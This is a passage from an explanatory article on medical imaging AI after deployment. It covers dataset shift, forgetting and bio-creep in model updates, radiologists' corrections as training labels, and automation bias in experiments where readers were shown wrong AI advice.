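Confusing the two causes would lead to missed findings or false flags. The following figures assume that the logits follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without the finding. If the prevalence has doubled and the hospital uses prediction alignment, the number of flags returns to 1,400, but sensitivity falls from 90% to about 85% and the tool misses about 150 patients instead of 100. If the images have become sharper and the hospital adds 0.75 to the logits without changing the threshold, the tool produces about 2,500 flags a month,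 four in five of them false. Roschewitz and colleagues warn against using their correction automatically when the cause of a shift is unclear.

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) later proposed a way to tell such causes apart without diagnoses for the new images. The software first estimates the new prevalence from the tool's scores. It then resamples older images with known diagnoses to match that prevalence, and uses a general-purpose network to compare their features with those of the new images. At the example hospital, it would build a set of old radiographs in which 10% show the finding. If the new radiographs resemble this set, the prevalence has changed. If they still look different, the images have changed, and a further comparison of the scores shows whether the prevalence has changed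 as well.

They tested the method on chest radiographs, mammograms and photographs of the retina, creating artificial shifts by changing the mix of patients or scanners. With 500 new images, it identified a prevalence shift 85% of the time and an acquisition shift 89% of the time. With 1,000 images, it identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed ones. It cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new kind of patient. Since it uses no new diagnoses, it also cannot detect a change in diagnostic criteria.

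Real shifts can have several causes at once. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys whose performance dropped sharply when researchers ran it in the background on new patients. These patients were younger than those in the training data (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side. The images also looked different after identical processing. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney improved the AUC only slightly.

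### Forgetting and bio-creep

Retraining can adapt a model to new images, but it can also cause *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of abilities the model learned earlier. Training changes the parameters to reduce errors on the cases supplied, and the ordinary procedure does not protect the parameters that other cases depend on. The pneumothorax model that improved on Boston radiographs and got worse on those from the NIH shows the same pattern. Developers can reduce the risk by mixing old cases with the new ones and testing each version on both.

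Performance can also decline in small steps that each look acceptable. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. A new drug can pass a "non-inferiority" test even if it is slightly worse than the existing one. If the next drug is then tested against that one, the losses can add up.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) applied the idea to AI updates in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They call an update acceptable if no performance measure falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves. Suppose the margin is two percentage points, and each update to the example hospital's tool lowers sensitivity by 1.5 points and raises specificity by 0.1. A policy that compares each version with the one before it could approve every update, given enough test data. After six updates, sensitivity would be 81% and specificity 90.6%. Each month,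 the tool would miss 95 patients instead of 50 and raise 57 fewer false flags.

Comparing every version with the original limits this decline, but it allows the tool to lose later gains. A manufacturer could replace an update that raised sensitivity to 95% with one that has a sensitivity of 88.5%. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unacceptable update will pass. If a manufacturer proposes 20 unacceptable updates, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 64%.

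In simulations by Feng and colleagues, bio-creep occurred regularly under both simple policies. Stricter policies, which limit the error rate across the whole series of tests, controlled it without blocking many useful updates. In these simulations, the patients and the source of the data never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier guarantees hold only under that condition. They may therefore fail when drift is the reason for the update.

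### New errors in a better version

Even an update that improves average accuracy can introduce errors on cases the old version got right. An update is *backward compatible* to the extent that it avoids this. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, measure it with two scores:

- Backward trust compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.
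- Backward error compatibility is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made.

Suppose the old version classified 9,000 of 10,000 radiographs correctly and the new one classifies 9,300 correctly, but 250 of the new version's 700 errors are on radiographs that the old version got right. The new version is then correct on 8,750 of the 9,000 radiographs that the old version got right, so trust compatibility is 97%. The old version also misclassified 450 of the 700 radiographs that the new version gets wrong, so error compatibility is 64%. The new version makes fewer errors overall, but more than a third of them are new to the radiologists.

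Retraining a model can introduce new errors even without new data. Srivastava and colleagues trained a simple credit-risk model twice on the same cases, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. Average accuracy was 70.5% both times, but about 22% of the second model's errors were on cases that the first had classified correctly.

Wrong labels can cause much larger losses. In another experiment, they trained the old version on a small, clean dataset of letter and digit images. They then retrained it on five times as many images, after swapping some labels between look-alike characters, such as zero and the letter o. With 25% label noise, overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on zeros fell from 89% to 10%. Accuracy on the capital Z fell from 79% to 21%, although they had not changed its labels. None of their experiments used medical data, but a radiology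 model retrained on unchecked corrections could likewise improve on average while losing the ability to detect a particular finding.

During training, developers can penalize the new version more heavily for errors on cases that the old version got right. When Srivastava and colleagues did this for a model that classifies photographs, accuracy and compatibility improved. Accuracy on the categories with wrong labels was still lower than it would have been with clean labels.

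The most recent clinical evidence on unstable updates comes from diabetes care and involves no images. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) used glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict weeks with frequent severe high blood sugar. The study divided each of four datasets into six consecutive periods and compared four ways of updating a logistic regression model. Retraining on all past data gave an average AUC of about 0.65, compared with about 0.61 for retraining on the latest period alone and 0.59 to 0.62 for no updates.

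They also measured arbitrariness, the extent to which models trained on different random samples of the same data disagree about the same person. It was 0.07 to 0.08 for models trained on all past data and 0.11 for models trained on only the latest period. Up to 7% of predictions changed from one version to the next. Predictions were less stable for girls, older children and children from poorer households, and average accuracy did not always reveal these differences.

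The results on fairness are less clear. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on only the latest period consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their averages support this for age, where the gap in sensitivity was 0.17 with the latest period alone and 0.12 with all past data. But the gap between boys and girls was smaller with the latest period alone (0.13 versus 0.16). The models were also simple and not very accurate, so the figures are weak evidence of how large these effects would be in a neural network that reads scans.

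### Readers who know the old version

Radiologists who use a tool every day learn where it tends to fail. For example, a tool might often mistake the crossing of two ribs for a nodule and miss nodules behind the heart, but be reliable at the top of the lungs. A radiologist who knows this dismisses flags at rib crossings after a glance, searches carefully behind the heart and spends less time on the top of the lungs. The manufacturer then releases a version that makes fewer errors overall. Its flags at rib crossings are now usually correct, and most of its misses are at the top of the lungs. If she keeps her old habits, she will dismiss real nodules at rib crossings and overlook others at the top of the lungs, and her reports may get worse even though the tool has improved.

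Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, cites a 2019 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which the joint performance of people and AI dropped sharply after an update and recovered as users learned how the new version behaved. The participants were not radiologists reading scans, so the size and duration of such a drop in a radiology department are unknown.

Hatherley argues that users adapt more slowly when they cannot tell what has changed. He uses the term *update opacity* for cases where experts cannot say why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. A radiologist who sees a new result for a familiar kind of image then cannot judge whether the tool has improved or deteriorated on such images, and may trust the new result just because it is newer. Someone who reads for two hospitals with separately updated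 copies of a tool could face the same problem within a single day.

One objection is that doctors also change their minds, and clinical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about a change of opinion, and that one model can affect far more decisions than one doctor. A hospital can still find out which version of a model is more accurate, without understanding why, by testing both on the same cases against a reference standard. Hatherley accepts that such tests are essential, but points out that they measure the tool alone, while patients depend on how well the tool and its user perform together.

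He considers several remedies. Software could explain why two versions disagree, but such explanations only approximate what the models do and may inspire too much confidence. Manufacturers could issue an "update card" with each version, listing changes in performance, training data and known weaknesses. This would be impractical if updates came every few days, and general figures may not help with a particular image. Developers could aim for high backward compatibility, so that the new version keeps the old one's correct answers. In the example, that would protect the radiologist at the top of the lungs, where she relies on the tool, but she would still dismiss correct flags at rib crossings until someone told her that the tool had improved there.

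## What a radiologist's correction tells the model

Collecting radiologists' corrections is an easy way to get labelled cases for updating a tool after drift, but some corrections reveal much more about the patient than others. A click on a "reject" button shows only that one reader disagreed with one output, whereas a biopsy shows whether the tissue contained cancer. If the database stores both as a negative label, whoever updates the tool can no longer tell them apart.

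### Kinds of feedback

| Feedback | What it is evidence of | How often it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject click | One reader's opinion of one output | When the reader chooses to click | Covers mostly flagged cases and gives no reason |
| Edited contour | Where the reader thinks the lesion ends | Only with tools that draw outlines | An unedited outline may be correct or unchecked |
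| Rating | How useful the reader found the output | For a minority of cases | Mixes accuracy with speed and wording |
| Signed report | The diagnosis that other doctors act on | For nearly every case | Omits findings, and the reader may have seen the AI output |
| Blinded adjudication | What experts see in the image without the AI | For small samples | Experts can all miss the same faint sign |
| Biopsy or follow-up | Whether the patient had the disease | Days to years later, for some patients | Rare for patients whose images looked normal |

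A click to accept or reject a result gives the model little information. If a tool marks three possible nodules and the radiologist rejects the result, the record does not show which marks were wrong. An edited contour is much more specific. Suppose a tool outlines a brain bleed on a CT scan and the radiologist extends the outline by 3 ml. At a resolution of one cubic millimetre, this edit relabels 3,000 points in the image, and the network can learn from each. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) also rates contour edits as more informative than a record of agreement or disagreement.

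Hospitals can also infer feedback from what radiologists do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) compares the output of a tool for detecting clots in the lung arteries with the diagnoses that 169 radiologists signed. It also measures how often radiologists hovered over the tool's positive notifications before signing. Hovering suggests that a radiologist noticed the notification, but it does not show whether it changed the diagnosis.

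Signed reports are plentiful, so researchers often treat them as correct. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* tested a tool for brain bleeds against neuroradiologists' reports on 4,203 CT scans and found a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%. In such a test, any bleed that the tool detects and the neuroradiologist misses counts as a false positive. *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) instead used expert consensus as the reference for 527 consecutive scans. Consensus reduces the effect of one reader's mistakes, but it takes more expert time.

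Biopsies and later tests come closest to the truth, although a patient's condition can change before the test. CathEF, one of the tools that Kadoury and colleagues run, uses X-ray video to estimate how well the heart pumps. A study of 207 patients used ultrasound scans taken within seven days as the reference standard, and the tool performed worse when the ultrasound came more than two days later. Some of these apparent errors may be real changes in the heart.

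### How the labels become distorted

Radiologists often disagree. Suppose one radiologist records every lung nodule and another ignores those smaller than 6 mm. The label for a 5 mm nodule depends on who reads the scan. If both read a similar mix of scans, the model will tend to learn an intermediate score for small nodules. If the second radiologist reads mostly emergency scans, the model may learn to give small nodules a low score whenever the image comes from the emergency department's scanner. Luo, Yousefirizi and colleagues (2025), in *Physician-in-the-Loop Active Learning in Radiology Artificial Intelligence Workflows*, recommend using labels agreed by several readers, for example when junior and senior radiologists differ. This evens out personal habits but leaves the errors that the readers share, including any they picked up from the AI.

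Another problem is that feedback on flagged cases alone doesn't reveal missed findings. If radiologists at the example hospital click "accept" or "reject" on every flag, the hospital learns that 32% of flags are correct, but nothing about the 50 patients a month whose findings the tool missed.

A hospital that adjusts the tool to please its radiologists could then make it worse. Suppose the hospital raises the threshold until sensitivity falls to 80%. If the scores follow the same bell curves as in the earlier drift example, the tool produces 400 correct flags and about 400 false ones. The acceptance rate rises from 32% to 50%, and the radiologists have far fewer false alarms to dismiss, but the tool misses 100 patients a month instead of 50.

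Software that extracts labels from reports may also record a finding as absent when the report doesn't mention it. A radiologist who looks for pneumonia on a chest radiograph may see an old, healed rib fracture and leave it out of the report because it does not affect treatment. Suppose 300 of the hospital's 10,000 patients have such a fracture, but the reports mention it for only 120 of them. If a fracture tool flags 90% of both the reported and the unreported fractures, 162 of its correct flags will count as false positives. Recalibrating the tool on these labels would lower its average score from 3% to 1.2%. The fixed report templates that González and colleagues recommend could prevent this if they let the radiologist choose between "present", "absent" and "not assessed". The hospital could then leave the unassessed cases out of the training data.

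Radiologists may also be reluctant to put a disagreement on record. In March 2026, speakers at the European Congress of Radiology (ECR) discussed a pilot project to add a button for rejecting AI findings to radiologists' image-viewing software. According to Carey (2026), in *ECR*, some attendees worried that someone could later use a recorded disagreement against them. For example, if a radiologist rejected a flag on a faint shadow that turned out a year later to be cancer, her click would prove that she saw the warning and dismissed it. If she had ignored the button, the record might not show whether she had noticed the flag. Radiologists have most reason to avoid the button when they are unsure, so the log may be missing the borderline cases that could improve the model most.

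Hugh Harvey, a radiologist who spoke at the session, estimated that radiologists who use AI see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of their reports, but very few people publish them. He partly blamed manufacturers, because busy radiologists will not search the documentation for an email address to report a single case. Harvey wanted hospitals to look at trends. If every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI is probably at fault, but if only one does, that radiologist may be.

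This is a reasonable way to sort complaints, but it gives radiologists another reason to keep quiet. The radiologist who disagrees most often may also be the one who checks the AI most carefully. Trends in the log also depend on how willing radiologists are to record their overrides. Radiologists at the example hospital override the tool 980 times a month. If they record one override in five, the log will contain 196. If the hospital then promises not to use the log in disciplinary cases and they start recording half, it will contain 490, although the tool has not changed. Another speaker, Sergey Morozov, insisted that somebody has to check what radiologists reject.

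### The PACS-AI dashboard

Kadoury and colleagues have put some of these ideas into practice with PACS-AI, free, open-source software installed at six Canadian institutions. It runs AI models on a hospital's own computers and displays the results in an image viewer. Clinicians can rate any result, and a negative rating opens a short questionnaire about the reason. A dashboard compares the approval rate with a threshold that the hospital sets, and crossing the threshold triggers a re-examination.

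Most of the available figures come from the Montreal Heart Institute, where the main models analyse X-ray videos of the coronary arteries. They therefore show how clinicians give feedback, but they don't show how radiologists in particular would. In the 13 weeks to August 3, 2026, clinicians rated 638 AI reports and approved 498 of them (78.1%). The 140 negative ratings gave these reasons:

| Reason | Ratings |
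|---|---|
| Missed a clinically relevant finding | 41 |
| Disagreement over a measurement | 33 |
| Unclear or wordy text | 24 |
| Wrong image series or side of the body | 19 |
| Slow result | 14 |
| Other | 9 |

The questionnaire makes the feedback much more useful. Retraining the network on more images would not fix the 38 complaints about wording and speed, and a wrong image series may mean the software selects images incorrectly.

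The approval rate is hard to interpret because clinicians rated only 638 of about 4,280 reports (14.9%). The overall rate could be anywhere from 12%, if they would have approved none of the unrated reports, to 97%, if they would have approved all of them. The real figure is unlikely to be near either extreme, but the ratings alone cannot narrow the range. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians review flagged and discordant cases more often than others, so agreement rates are biased estimates of accuracy. Approval rose over the 13 weeks, which could mean that the models or their presentation improved, or that dissatisfied clinicians stopped giving ratings.

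A trigger based on so few ratings would also produce false alarms. The clinicians gave about 49 ratings a week. If a hospital checked the approval rate weekly against a threshold of 70%, and the true rate stayed at 78%, chance alone would push the measured rate below the threshold in about one week in ten. Pooling several weeks of ratings would reduce false alarms but delay detection of a real problem.

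### Choosing which cases to ask about

Active learning, in which the software itself asks for labels on the images that would help it most, replaces some of this voluntary feedback with targeted questions. Luo and colleagues describe three ways to find such images:

- In *stream-based sampling*, the software considers each new image as it arrives and requests a label if the model is unsure.
- In *pool-based sampling*, it ranks a whole archive before choosing, which takes more computing power but can pick out rare diseases that a case-by-case rule would miss.
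- In *query synthesis*, it generates artificial images with ambiguous features. Some of these look unrealistic, and busy radiologists may not want to spend time on them.

One common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the score p:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 0.69, for a score of 50%. It is only 0.06 for a score of 1%, so a cancer with that score would be near the bottom of the list. Luo and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on 5% to 50% of the labels were about as accurate as models trained on all of them. But the selected cases do not represent the hospital's patients. If the tool is well calibrated, about half the images with scores near 50% show the finding, so a hospital that estimated prevalence from these images would get about 50% instead of 5%. Adding some randomly chosen images would help the hospital find cancers with low scores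 and estimate prevalence more accurately.

Labelling also takes time, which Luo and colleagues note is not covered by current reimbursement. In two studies they cite, radiologists already spent 37% and 44% of their reading-room time on tasks other than interpreting images. They know of few or no commercial radiology products designed for active learning. *Pre-deployment assessment of an AI model to assist radiologists*, which concerns a tool that identifies implanted devices on chest radiographs, suggests giving continuing education credits to radiologists who check the tool's results.

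Radiologists can label images faster by reviewing the AI's labels than by starting from scratch, but they then see the AI's answer before forming their own opinion. Luo and colleagues advise against letting new labels change the working tool directly. They recommend collecting the labels in large batches, testing the updated model on outside data and releasing it only after regulatory approval.

### What the brain metastases study shows

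Luo and colleagues cite a study of brain metastases, tumours that have spread to the brain from elsewhere, as an example of radiologists' feedback reducing false positives. The American College of Radiology (ACR) also says it shows how corrections can lead to "fewer false positives over time". The study, *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* (Dikici, Bigelow and colleagues, 2020), proposes a system in which neuroradiologists add, move or delete the AI's marks on MRI scans. A database stores the edits, and a separate computer periodically retrains the model on them.

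The model first searches the scan for bright or dark blobs, which yields about 72,600 candidates per scan. A neural network then examines a small cube around each candidate and estimates the probability that it is a metastasis. To simulate the growth of feedback, Dikici and colleagues trained and tested the model on three successively larger sets of annotated scans, setting the threshold each time to detect 90% of the metastases.

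| Annotated exams | Patients | False positives per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 85 | 14.2 |
| 155 | 120 | 9.78 |
| 217 | 158 | 9.12 |

They used fivefold cross-validation. They divided the patients into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each group had served as the test set. In each round, no patient was in both the training and test groups, so the model was not tested on scans it had been trained on.

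The results show that the model improved with more annotated scans, but not that it learned from corrections. The deployment was simulated, so no version of the model was put into use and had its errors marked. The pattern also looks like an ordinary effect of sample size. Adding the first 62 exams reduced false positives by 4.4 per patient, while adding the next 62 reduced them by only 0.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may also come from easier scans, because the test patients changed along with the training patients. Dikici and colleagues conclude that the amount of data was a determining factor in accuracy.

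The annotations may not have been corrections. For details of the model and data, the 2020 study refers to *Automated Brain Metastases Detection Framework for T1-Weighted Contrast-Enhanced 3D MRI* (Dikici, Ryu and colleagues, 2019). That paper covers the same number of exams and patients and reports the same final figure of 9.12, but it describes a plain test of detection, with no feedback step. One radiologist outlined the metastases by hand in a custom program. The program could also load and edit existing outlines, but the paper does not mention showing the radiologist any AI output, so the labels were probably independent of the AI. That would make them better training data, but the study could not then show what happens when a model learns from readers who have seen its answers.

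A fair test would train two versions of the same model, one on 124 exams on which radiologists had corrected the AI's marks and the other on 124 exams that radiologists had annotated from scratch. Researchers would then compare both versions against a reference standard on the same new patients. If the version trained on corrected exams performed as well, and those exams took less time to annotate, that would support learning from corrections.

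A more recent study of breast tissue under the microscope shows how a weak test can mislead. In *Towards Human-AI Collaboration System for the Detection of Invasive Ductal Carcinoma*, Han, Eldaly and Oyelere (2025) took 40 images that their model had misclassified, added them to the training data with their correct labels, and tested the retrained model on the same 40 images. Accuracy rose to between 70% and 85% in four repetitions, from a starting figure that was 0% only because every image had been chosen for being misclassified. The labels came from a public dataset. The test shows that a network can memorize the correct labels for some of the images it got wrong, but not that it makes fewer mistakes on new patients.

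### Retraining in Oslo and Moscow

No published study appears to have retrained a radiology model on corrections from routine work and compared it, on new patients, with a similar model trained without them. In the closest study, *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model*, Liu, Nesvold and colleagues (2025) ran a tool for detecting brain bleeds at two Oslo sites from June to August 2024. Of 2,167 patients who had a CT scan, 154 had a bleed according to their radiology reports. Radiologists viewed the tool's output, marked its errors and corrected its outlines. The second version of the model had been trained on about 460 scans with bleeds, and Liu and colleagues then retrained it with 40 newly annotated ones.

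Sensitivity for the 154 bleeds rose from 83.1% to 90.3%, or 11 more bleeds detected, and the AUC rose from 0.913 to 0.949. This is a large gain from 9% more training cases. It may mean that corrected errors are especially instructive, but some scans may also have been in both the training and test sets. The 154 test cases appear to include every bleed from the three months, and the 40 training cases came from the same platform during the same trial. If the sets overlapped, the model was partly tested on scans it had learned from. On a separate set of 220 scans kept out of training, the AUC rose only from 0.984 to 0.994. Sensitivity rose from 98.6% to 100%, or one more bleed out of 70, while specificity fell from 94% to 90%.

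The specificity figures are difficult to interpret. Liu and colleagues used the same 150 scans without bleeds in both tests, chosen because earlier versions had wrongly flagged them, so specificity in everyday use would probably be higher. The second version's specificity was also 94% in one test and 88.7% in the other, although the same model, scans and threshold should have given the same result. The signed reports used to confirm the bleeds may themselves have been influenced by the AI. The tool took an average of three minutes to produce its result and radiologists signed their reports after an average of 35 minutes, so many of them could have seen the result first.

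In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025) describe a similar approach on a much larger scale in Moscow. They followed a commercial tool that processed about 593,000 mammography examinations in 2021 and 2022. Testers and radiologists sent feedback to the developer, who updated the model. Its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.91 on a test set of 100 examinations. Two experts had agreed on the labels using medical records and, for cancers, biopsy results, so the labels are stronger evidence than signed reports. However, the study cannot separate the effect of radiologists' feedback from that of other changes the developer made. Some of the authors worked for the developer.

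The Moscow team avoided one of the biases in voluntary feedback. Each month, they randomly selected examinations for an expert to review, 20 at first and later 80, so the reviews did not depend on anyone choosing to complain. The expert's average score for the tool's output rose from 63.4 to 72.0 out of 100. But to grade the tool's marks and written findings, the expert had to see them while judging the images.

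## Automation bias in experiments with wrong AI advice

Most radiologists who correct an AI tool can see its marks, as the expert in Moscow could. When they agree with a mark, they may have recognized a tumour or simply trusted the software. To separate the two, researchers show readers AI advice known to be wrong and count how often they follow it.

### Commission and omission

*Automation bias* can make a radiologist follow an AI against the available evidence, both when it flags a finding and when it flags nothing. Sánchez (2026) writes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that researchers first described the bias in aviation and later in clinical decision support software. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) call the two kinds of error it leads to commission and omission. A radiologist makes an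 *error of commission* when she acts on a wrong flag, for example by ordering a CT scan for a "nodule" that is only two ribs crossing, and an *error of omission* when she misses a finding because the AI did not flag it.

Radiologists can check a wrong flag more easily than they can catch a finding the AI missed, because a flag usually points to a place in the image where they can look and decide. If there is no flag, they can only check by searching the whole image as if they had no AI.

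People may defer to any confident adviser, not just to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy similarly whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert.

### Complacency, anchoring and justified reliance

*Complacency* is a failure to check. A complacent radiologist skims the lung behind the heart because the tool usually marks any nodules there, and so never sees a faint nodule that the tool missed. A more careful colleague might search the same area, see the nodule and dismiss it because the tool left it unmarked. Both write the same report, which omits the nodule, but eye tracking can help to tell the two errors apart.

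*Why we still miss breast cancers* defines anchoring as staying with an initial diagnosis even when new information contradicts it. Anchoring can make a radiologist reject good advice from the AI if she has already made her own diagnosis. If the AI's answer comes first, it can become the anchor, and anchoring is then hard to separate from automation bias.

Following the AI can also be reasonable. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a study of 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, readers had a higher average AUC with AI than without it. It is hard to judge a radiologist who follows a tool that is usually better than she is but is wrong in this case.

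Suppose a radiologist classifies 80 of 100 ambiguous shadows correctly on her own, the tool classifies 90 correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26 shadows, and the tool will be right on 18 of these and she will be right on the other 8. If she can't tell when the tool is wrong, she does best to follow it every time, which gives her 90 correct answers instead of 80. She will then get wrong the 8 shadows that she would have classified correctly on her own, and an experiment that tested only those 8 would make her look badly biased.

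Whether a radiologist who accepts a wrong AI flag is biased depends on what she knew about the case. If the shadow looked ambiguous and she had good reason to trust the tool, she was unlucky. If she recognized the shadow as a scar from an operation that the tool had no record of, and still accepted the flag, she ignored better evidence than the tool had. Most experiments record only her answer, so they cannot distinguish bad luck from bias. The distinction matters less to someone who wants to use her answer as a training label, because even when she is right to defer to the tool, her answer does not independently confirm that the tool is correct.

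### Following a wrong suggestion

The largest effects come from a study with invented advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 mean normal or benign and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. The system suggested the correct category for each of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), gives the size of each group.

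| Readers | Correct rating after a correct suggestion | Correct rating after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions, inexperienced readers rated between two and three correctly on average, and very experienced readers between five and six. Dratsch told RSNA that he had expected wrong advice to influence the less experienced readers, but was surprised that it also affected the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of experience.

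The table compares correct with wrong suggestions, not reading with AI to reading without it. If some of the 12 mammograms were hard to classify, readers would have made mistakes on them even without AI, so the advice may not explain the whole gap of 37 to 60 percentage points. A wrong rating also does not prove that the reader copied the suggestion, because the scale has several wrong categories. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, uses a stricter measure and counts an answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion.

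The readers also made the opposite mistake, choosing a different category in about a fifth of the cases where the system's suggestion was correct.

Inexperienced readers were particularly likely to follow AI suggestions that were too high. Dratsch and colleagues measured how far these suggestions shifted readers' ratings and found an average degree of bias of 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. Inexperienced readers were also less confident in their own ratings, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. Readers who doubt their own judgement have more reason to defer to the AI, so some of this difference may be justified reliance.

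*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer difference between beginners and experts. The study tested a commercial tool that marks aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, on brain scans. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The tool put at least one false mark on ten of the scans. Three readers were residents with a year or less of experience in brain imaging, three were qualified radiologists and three were qualified neuroradiologists.

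The readers rated each artery segment from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). For the segments falsely marked by the AI, the residents gave a 1 in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI and in 7 with it. Among the qualified radiologists, the number of 1s fell from 18 to 14, which could be due to chance, and among the neuroradiologists it stayed at 19. The residents' doubts also led them to ask for more follow-up MRI scans, for 21 of the 30 false findings with the AI compared with 9 without it.

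But the residents also had the most to gain from the tool. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, so they found 11 more aneurysms in 36 chances. In this set of scans, relying on the tool therefore produced nearly as many extra detections as extra unnecessary scans, and a missed aneurysm can be fatal. Taking every mark seriously was arguably sensible for them, even though it led to errors of commission.

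Some readers may also follow a flag without believing it. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up on a mark even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. Their judgement of the image would be sound, but they would make the same recommendation as a radiologist whom the mark had convinced. The radiologists at the ECR session who worried about recorded disagreements had a similar motive.

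### Missing what the AI did not mark

Many of Kim's readers assumed that the manufacturer had designed the tool to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. The study did not test whether this confidence was justified, because it included no cases in which the AI had missed an aneurysm. A study of mammograms did test this and found a large effect among experienced readers.

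Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same ones with a commercial AI tool, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers knew from biopsies or three years of follow-up which women had cancer. They deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 women without cancer whose mammograms it marked.

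On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The typical reader found ten of these cancers without the tool, but only five or six with it.

The eye-tracking data suggest that readers searched slightly less with AI. On the cancers that the tool missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort and fewer pauses. This may be part of the explanation, but the difference amounts to less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Some readers may well have looked at the cancer and decided that it was harmless because the tool had not marked it. To test this, researchers would need to check whether readers' eyes rested on the cancers they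 missed.

More surprisingly, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it on the 14 mammograms that the tool marked wrongly. The typical reader correctly cleared three of the 14 women without AI and five or six with it, so the wrong marks did not cause more errors of commission overall. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the tool displayed three false marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did so with it.

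One possible reason is that the low scores reassured readers that even the marked regions were probably harmless. Another is that readers may have stopped worrying about other areas they had found suspicious, because the tool left those unmarked. If so, the same trust in the absence of marks would have led them both to clear healthy women and to miss cancers.

A third possible explanation is the order of the readings. Every reader worked first without AI and then with it. If readers simply became less willing to recall women in the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women even without the tool. Taib and colleagues could have checked this by having half the readers start with AI. The drop in sensitivity seems too large for a general change in caution to explain all of it, but the study cannot show how much it explains.

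Taib and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. They add that this should not increase the number of marks, because the median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. Manufacturers therefore cannot simply lower the threshold, because that would add marks. The study's advice may suit experienced screening readers better than beginners, since the residents in Kim's study dismissed false marks less easily.

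### Changing one's mind

Readers who form an opinion before seeing the AI output might resist wrong advice better. Rainey and colleagues recorded such first opinions from 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who judged whether X-rays of the arm and hand showed an abnormality. Radiographers take the images, and in the UK some also report on them. Each participant judged three examinations, randomly chosen from 21, first from the images alone, then with a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis and its stated confidence.

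The AI was a research model that had done well on its test data but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. It classified one abnormal examination as normal with 99.3% confidence, so the confidence percentages on the screen were a poor guide to its reliability. The table shows participants' accuracy before they saw any AI output and after they had seen all of it.

| Participants | AI correct: before | AI correct: after | AI wrong: before | AI wrong: after |
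|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3% | 57.3% | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 64.3% |

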